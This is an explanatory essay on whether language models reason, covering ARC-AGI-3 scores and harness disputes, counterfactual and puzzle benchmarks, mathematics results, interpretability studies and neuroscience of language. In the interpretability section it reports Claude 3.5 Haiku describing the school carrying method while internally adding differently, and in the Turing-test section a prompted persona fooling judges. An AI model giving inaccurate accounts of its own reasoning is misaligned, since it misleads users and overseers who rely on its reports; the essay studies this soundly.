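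Despite its suspicions, the foundation credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems that their past learning doesn't cover. This matters because Chollet is one of the most prominent sceptics about LLMs. The foundation adds that the models reason well only where they have plenty of knowledge and where developers could check answers automatically, and that human reasoning isn't limited in this way.

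How well people reason also depends on what a problem is about. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and say which ones they need to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most get it wrong. When later researchers used a rule about the legal drinking age, which has the same logical form, most people got it right.

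### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games test adaptability because the player has to experiment to learn what the keys do and how to win, whereas earlier ARC puzzles supplied all the evidence at once.

The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar objects. To make practice less useful, the foundation built the private games around different mechanics from those in the 25 public ones. It also scores players by how few actions they need:

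score for a level = (actions a person took / actions the model took)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. The score can go slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more than early ones, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total.

The highest score at the release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model would get that score if it finished only the first level of every game and took about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. Two later models did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for another one they knew from training. Sometimes they beat a level without learning why, so they couldn't apply what had worked to the next level.

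The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, so in some games as many as eight of the ten may have failed.

Models then improved quickly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. Models took about five years to do well on the original ARC, and about six months to do well on the games.

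### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Most people who heard about Astra's result heard a different figure, 99.9%. Both figures are genuine. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested the model with two harnesses, which are programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

With the standard harness, the model loses its private working after every move and keeps only the notes that it chose to write in its reply. It is rather like playing chess with no memory of your earlier thoughts except what you jotted down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the private working from one move to the next and to condense long histories. The choice of harness made more difference than how much reasoning the model did:

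| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol was tested with the standard harness, so the comparison credits the newer model with an advantage that came from its harness, the software around the model. With the same harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

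OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. Chollet accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he regarded general settings available to every customer as fair but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

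The standard figure is better for comparing models, because every company's model plays under the same conditions. The adapter's figure seems at least as relevant to whether Astra can adapt to an unfamiliar game, since the human players also kept their memories between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the adapter. That is a reason not to rank companies by the adapter's figure, but it doesn't change how well Astra played.

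The newest scores do not continue the standard series. ARC Prize lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, but that is the adapter result, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 also needed an adapter.

### How much the games prove

With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. It kept notes on the rules of each game in its own code-like shorthand, which it used, for example, to list the order in which to lengthen and shorten certain coloured parts. This is hard to describe as repeating something from its training data.

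The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it. Cost matters if intelligence means achieving a lot with few resources, but it may not matter for long, because models of a given ability tend to get cheaper to run.

A more serious objection is that Chollet's own definition of intelligence also takes account of what a system knew beforehand. The games measure only the experience a player gets during the game and leave out the model's earlier training, which might include many similar games. By this definition, a person who takes 20 moves without any practice may have shown more intelligence than a model that takes 10 after years' worth of it.

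Some models also do well on one version of the test and badly on the next. Inkling 2 Small, by the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A person who was good at the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 would probably not do this badly at the games in ARC-AGI-3. So, at least for smaller models, a high ARC-AGI-2 score doesn't show the broad ability it would suggest in a person.

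ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. It points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and a definite way to win. This supports the view that Astra is not AGI much more than it supports the view that Astra cannot adapt at all.

### Familiar problems with a twist

Researchers can test reasoning by changing a familiar problem so that a memorised answer no longer works. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with eleven kinds of task. In one, the models had to add numbers in base nine, where the digits stop at 8. In ordinary arithmetic 35 + 47 is 82, but in base nine it is 83, because the carry happens at nine instead of ten. In another, knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a chess game, and the model had to say whether an opening was legal.

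Wu and colleagues also checked that the models had understood the changed conditions. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at ordinary addition and much worse in base nine. The models generally did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the usual versions. So they had learned something general about addition, but much of what they had learned worked only in base ten.

GPT-4 often got sums in base nine wrong, even when it wrote out its working. Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten, and would be slower, but a person who understands carrying can get the sum right by going slowly.

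In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a similar test, *GSM-Symbolic*, based on school arithmetic problems. They added remarks that sounded relevant but weren't, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, though by about 17% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

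Both tests are good evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024, and they help explain why so many of Højer's respondents thought LLMs lacked reasoning. The tests can't show how often a model of late 2026 makes such mistakes. The smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that the weakness was a matter of degree and that newer training methods reduced it.

### Longer and longer puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers published a more famous paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made steadily harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

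Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models were ahead, but past a certain puzzle size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits and didn't reason consistently from one puzzle to another.

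Alex Lawsen replied a few days later in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes, but some of its objections are good:

- The researchers counted a puzzle as failed if any move was wrong or missing. For the largest towers, a full list of moves wouldn't fit in the space the models had, and some models said that they were stopping for this reason.
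- Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The researchers marked the models wrong for not solving it.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for a large tower, instead of the moves themselves, models could write one.

Scoring the whole list as right or wrong can also make a small weakness look like a sudden collapse. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and that mistakes are independent. Its chance of a perfect list is then

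*p*^(2^*n* − 1)

With *p* = 0.999, the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. The model is as accurate on each move with twelve discs as with seven, but it has to make about thirty times as many moves. Most people who know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in the 4,095 moves that twelve discs require.

These objections don't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc tower almost every time but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Neither the length of the answer nor an accumulation of small errors can account for that. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen many Towers of Hanoi in training and few river crossings of this kind. If so, its success at the tower came partly from familiarity, as a sceptic would say. But the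 result was about one model and one puzzle in the first half of 2025, and it doesn't support the broader conclusion many people drew from the title, that reasoning models don't reason.

### Mathematics that nobody had published

New mathematical problems are a good test of reasoning because no training data can contain the answers. Models' results on them have changed quickly. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, and experts marked the proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*). One model scored 25% and every other model scored less than 5%. That July, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was enough for a gold medal.

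Olympiad problems are hard, but they are designed to have neat solutions. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research, and kept the answers encrypted for a week. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that their system, Aletheia, solved six of the ten, according to most of the experts they consulted. The experts disagreed about one of those six. Aletheia gave no solution to the other four.

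Results on open problems show many more failures. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, went through 700 questions by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of the answers that the system put forward and found that:

- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős can't have intended.
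- 13 properly settled the question. Eight of these turned out to have solutions in older publications, and five seemed to be new.

The system therefore produced a new solution to fewer than one question in a hundred. Feng and colleagues concluded that these questions had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Reporting only the five successes would give a very misleading impression of how reliable the system was. But anyone who says that such systems can only repeat what they have read has to explain where the five new proofs came from. Human mathematicians also have far more bad ideas than good ones, though they usually notice the bad ones before sharing them.

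Later claims are bolder and harder to assess. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks of points and lines. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. It gives no count of failed attempts for either result. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so a sceptic may reasonably give more weight to tests the company had no part in.

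### Finding the shortest rule

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) drew a much more sceptical conclusion from their own test, *SuperARC*, which is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles despite its name. A model must continue a sequence of digits or write a program that produces it. The model earns the most credit for a short program that captures the rule behind the sequence, and little for one that just prints the digits.

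The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also used in their formula. Anyone who can compress 1,000 digits into a ten-word rule has found a pattern in them and can use it to predict the next digit. The researchers can also generate as many new sequences as they like, so a developer can't train a model on the answers.

The models of early 2025 did badly, often printing the digits instead of finding a rule. Newer versions weren't reliably better than older ones. The researchers concluded that progress in LLMs came from memorising more data. A method based on the researchers' own earlier work did better on short binary sequences.

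However, that method relies on a table the group made in advance by running huge numbers of tiny programs and recording their outputs. The method works well on short binary sequences but can't do much else. If it counts as more intelligent than an LLM, the test measures something much narrower than what most researchers mean by intelligence.

Short sequences also make it hard to tell insight from copying. In 01101001, the second half is the first half with the 0s and 1s swapped. But in an ordinary programming language, a program that applies this rule is longer than one that prints the eight digits. A model that wrote the printing program could have missed the pattern, or it could have given the shortest answer. The result is stronger for long sequences with a simple rule, where printing the digits is clearly a failure.

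### Passing for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges guessing at random would have picked the program half the time, so they chose GPT-4.5 over a real person more often than chance would predict. The result also meets the standard in Turing's prediction.

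Jones and Bergen had told the model to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction, the same model passed for human only 36% of the time. The instruction can't have doubled the model's intelligence, so the score evidently depends a great deal on the persona the model is told to adopt. This is why few researchers treat the score as proof of intelligence.

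The result has some value. Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot, fooled judges only 23% of the time in the same experiment, so most of them weren't completely gullible. Playing a convincing role for five minutes also takes some command of language and some knowledge of what people are like. But most of the judges made small talk, where a good mimic is hard to detect.

### Mistakes in ordinary work

People who use these systems at work care more about whether the answers they get are right than about olympiads. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test in which a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

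That means it got 37.5% of them wrong at least once. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would have about a 91% chance of being right on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. It probably always gets some questions right and often misses others, but someone who asks only once doesn't know which kind they have asked.

A model may give different answers when it does the same sum five times, which a good accountant would rarely do. The simpler explanation is that the model applies the method unreliably, as tired accountants sometimes do, though a sceptic can take the inconsistency to mean that it doesn't really grasp the method. Either way, a model that can beat most people at an unfamiliar game can still be a poor choice for work that nobody checks.

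### Which reasons for denial still hold

An expert who said in January 2025 that LLMs couldn't work out unfamiliar rules, adapt to a situation without instructions, or produce a new proof would now have to withdraw or narrow the claim. Narrower versions are still defensible because the models may need far more practice than people do, they transfer skills less well from one kind of test to another, and they make mistakes in odd places.

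What the expert meant by an LLM also matters. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, models that answer without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly even on the original ARC puzzles. An expert who doubted that next-token training alone would produce reasoning may have been right about that and wrong only about how soon developers would add something else to it.

Several common reasons for denying that language models are intelligent don't depend on test scores. Perfect scores on every test above would not persuade someone who thinks that intelligence requires consciousness or a body, and they would not refute Bender's octopus argument. Critics who consider a chatbot's success at mathematics irrelevant to whether it is intelligent also can't cite failures, such as its trouble with the kiwi problem, as evidence that it isn't.

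Scores alone can't refute the objection that LLMs get their answers in the wrong way, but the objection is about what happens inside the model, which researchers can examine.

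## What is known about how models and brains work inside

A person can have all of a model's weights and still not know how the model adds two numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained network computes. Their work matters most to experts who judge intelligence by how a system works inside, as does neuroscience if those experts require the inner workings to be humanlike.

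### Tracing a computation

Some of the most detailed work comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. One question was how it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

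Looking at the network's units one by one doesn't help much, because a single unit typically responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore took a longer route:

1. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the first. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls this a replacement model. It has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
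2. They labelled the features by looking at the texts that activated each one.
3. For the sentence about Dallas, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer. They dropped the weak links, grouped similar features by hand, and drew what was left as a diagram.
4. They went back to the original model and interfered with it, to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

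The diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". So the model did use Texas as an intermediate step, at least in part.

The last step matters most because the diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. In the same way, an electrician's wiring plan may be wrong, but if you pull the fuse marked "kitchen" and the kitchen goes dark, the plan is probably right about the kitchen.

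### How one model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, two groups of features worked at the same time. One estimated roughly how big the answer should be, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model then combined the two results and answered 95. Children learn a different method, in which they add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

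This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit is enough to identify the right sum if the rough estimate is off by less than 5. For example, an estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. But when they checked the features again, they found the same parallel routes as before. They explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

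A sceptic could reasonably take this as proof that a model's account of its own reasoning is worth little. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't intelligent, because people also give false accounts of what they do. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

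The model had not memorised the answer to 36 + 59 either. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in other kinds of text, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds two 9s, the model gave 1998 instead. The model used the same feature in a sum and in a bibliography, which is a modest example of generalisation.

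The researchers also found some planning, which 58% of the respondents to Højer's survey thought LLMs lacked. The model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". The researchers then inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Planning one line ahead is far short of long-term planning, but a system that chose each word without regard to later ones wouldn't do it.

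Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. The replacement model also leaves out attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another, so the diagrams include its effects without explaining them. The examples show that these mechanisms exist in one small model, but not that they are typical.

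### Words that a model has ready but does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own models, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes side by side without our awareness. According to the theory, a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can draw on.

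To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers needed a way to find out which words the model was disposed to produce, whether or not it went on to produce them. At each layer, the network's state at a given word is a long list of numbers, *h*. They measured how a tiny change in *h* alters the final layer, both at that word and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

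*J* = average of (change in the final layer / small change in *h*)

The researchers multiply *h* by *J* and then apply the step that normally turns the final layer into words. The result is a ranked list of the words that this state tends to make the model produce. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such changes.

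When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers. But the lists for its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the instruction nor the answer. In other cases, the lists reflected a bug in some code or the function of a protein. When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This result is better evidence than the lists alone because it shows that the model was using the information.

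The resemblance to a brain is limited. In the theory, the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel in loops, while the model's operates during a single pass from the first layer to the last. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the two do some of the same jobs, and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. "Workspace" is the kind of hopeful name that McDermott warned against, but the researchers did test whether the model's workspace does what its name implies.

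Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in finding sophisticated thought inside it, and it decides who may examine the weights. It invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). The researchers revised their study partly in response to the two neuroscientists' questions. This criticism is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments. Outsiders can at least try the method on models whose weights are public, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example.

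### Predicting planets without finding gravity

A network can also predict very well without learning the rule behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

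Newton's mechanics explains such orbits by the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which make up the system's state. To test whether the network relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues retrained a copy of it on each of 100 small new tasks, with 100 examples per task. In every task, the right answer was a simple function of the state. They then looked at how each copy extrapolated to other orbits. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

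They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The true law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even mention distance. When the researchers used the same procedure on a simple program that had been given the true states, it found the right law every time.

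The results for the board game Othello are similar but easier to interpret. The state is now the position on the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and measured two things:

- respect for the state = P(same answer | same position)
- distinction between states = 1 − P(same answer | different positions)

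The transformer's rescaled scores were 0.70 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, although its preferred moves were nearly always legal. It tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, as if it had learned only what it needed to know about the board to play legally.

The network had still learned a good deal about the board, even though it didn't treat the position as a single thing. After further training to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, while a network with no earlier Othello training reached 75.4% after the same further training.

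In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit study's result to the way the first team represented space, rather than to a general inability of transformers to learn laws. The first team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and did so badly. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training, their network learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. They could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998).

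They had to limit the network's input to the last two positions to get forces instead. Those positions are enough for Newton's law, and the forces then appeared with an *R*² of about 0.999. But the network that was given a hundred positions and fitted ellipses made better predictions. Training for accurate prediction therefore doesn't automatically lead to the deeper law, and here it led to the shallower one. The two teams also measured different things, since a researcher may be able to read information from a network that the network wouldn't use in a new task.

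These are good reasons to doubt Sutskever's inference from successful prediction to a model of the world, but weaker reasons to deny that LLMs are intelligent, because people also predict things without knowing the laws behind them. Kepler predicted the motions of planets without knowing the law of gravitation, and people catch balls without knowing any mechanics. When the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students in 1980 to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, many drew it still curving, although it would move in a straight line.

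The networks in these experiments were also not LLMs. They were trained only on coordinates or moves, while an LLM's training data includes many texts about Newton. Vafa and colleagues did test three commercial LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. A model that can recite Newton's law but doesn't apply it has a real weakness, but the test covered only five solar systems.

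### Thinking without language

The best-known argument from neuroscience against LLMs begins with the areas of the brain that handle language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a network of these areas, mostly in the left half of the brain. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. But in brain scans it hardly responds when people do arithmetic, read computer code or work out what someone else believes, which are tasks that other networks handle.

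Brain scans can't show whether an area is necessary for a task, because an area that shows little activity might still contribute. Studying people with brain damage can test this, much as suppressing a feature does in a model. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other injury, can still solve mathematical problems, plan and reason about causes. For example, when shown that 123 goes with 321, they can tell that 456 goes with 654 (The New York Times, 2024).

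Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, used both methods to study logic. Healthy volunteers in a scanner had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. The language areas showed little or no response to the logical part of either task. Finding rules activated areas that respond to many kinds of difficult problem, and deduction activated a third set of areas. Two people with severe aphasia, who did no better than chance at understanding sentences, did as well on non-verbal logic tasks as people without brain damage.

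This is strong evidence that adults can reason without using their language areas. It doesn't show that they could have learned to reason without language, because both patients had language for decades before they lost it, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge. Some researchers point out that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on other mental tasks, though this could be because large injuries also damage neighbouring areas. Noam Chomsky and others reject the further claim that language is mainly for communication, but the argument about LLMs doesn't depend on that claim.

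### From the brain's language areas to chatbots

Benjamin Riley relies on this research in an essay that Futurism reported as showing that LLMs will never be intelligent. He argues that human thinking is "largely independent of human language" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Can't Think*) and that chatbots are "at their core" models of language (quoted in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*). He concludes that there is little reason to expect better language models to match human intelligence.

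Riley is right that fluent speech is poor evidence of thought. If people can have one without the other, a machine can too, so a chatbot's good grammar is weak evidence that it reasons well.

The rest of the argument uses "language" in two senses. In the brain research, it means what certain brain areas do, such as recognising words and combining them into sentences. In "language model", it means the data the network is trained on. People use all their mental abilities when they write, so a network that predicts their writing may have to reproduce some of the others as well. For example, the next word after "36 plus 59 is" depends on arithmetic, which the brain's language areas don't do. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that do this arithmetic, so training on language can produce more than the abilities that the brain research calls language.

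The findings from inside the models are also evidence against Riley's view. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the central part of the model's computation used much the same features each time. Inserting features for "hot", taken from an English sentence, made the model give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. So the model was using something more abstract than the words of any one language. In the workspace study, an intervention damaged Claude's complex reasoning but left its writing fluent, which suggests that the two are partly separate in Claude as well. The blog post *The Larger Language Mistake* also disputes that neuroscience can rule out thought in such systems.

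The neuroscientists themselves are more cautious than Riley. Hope Kean told PsyPost that LLMs "can convincingly emulate some/many forms of human reasoning". She also said that the brain's separation of language from logic might help explain both the models' successes and their typical failures.

Fedorenko, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and their colleagues had already applied the distinction to LLMs in a 2024 paper, without concluding that the models can't think. They separate formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an idea of what other people have in mind. They judged that the models were very good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence. They suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms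 for the two, as the brain has, and that these could be built in or develop during training. On this view, whether an LLM thinks depends on its functional competence.

### Which mechanism would count

Researchers are far from fully understanding either brains or language models. Brain scans can show that deduction takes place outside the language areas, but not how people deduce. Interpretability researchers can intervene in a model far more precisely than anyone can in a living brain, but they still can't explain most of what the model does.

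Researchers have found both similarities and differences between how models and brains work. Like most people, Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits, but it combines them with an estimate of the total instead of carrying. Someone who solves 36 + 59 by working out 36 + 60 − 1 doesn't carry either, but they are still adding, so a different method alone doesn't show that a model isn't adding.

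Researchers have not agreed on any mechanism that defines intelligence, so finding that a model lacks a particular mechanism doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. A sceptic who relies on mechanism therefore has to say which one intelligence requires. If it requires a compact model of causes, such as Newton's, people who catch balls by habit would fail in that respect too. Scientists proposed a workspace with looping signals to explain conscious access, and not all of them accept that theory. Human brains have separate systems for language and reasoning, but nobody has shown that a mind couldn't do both in one system.
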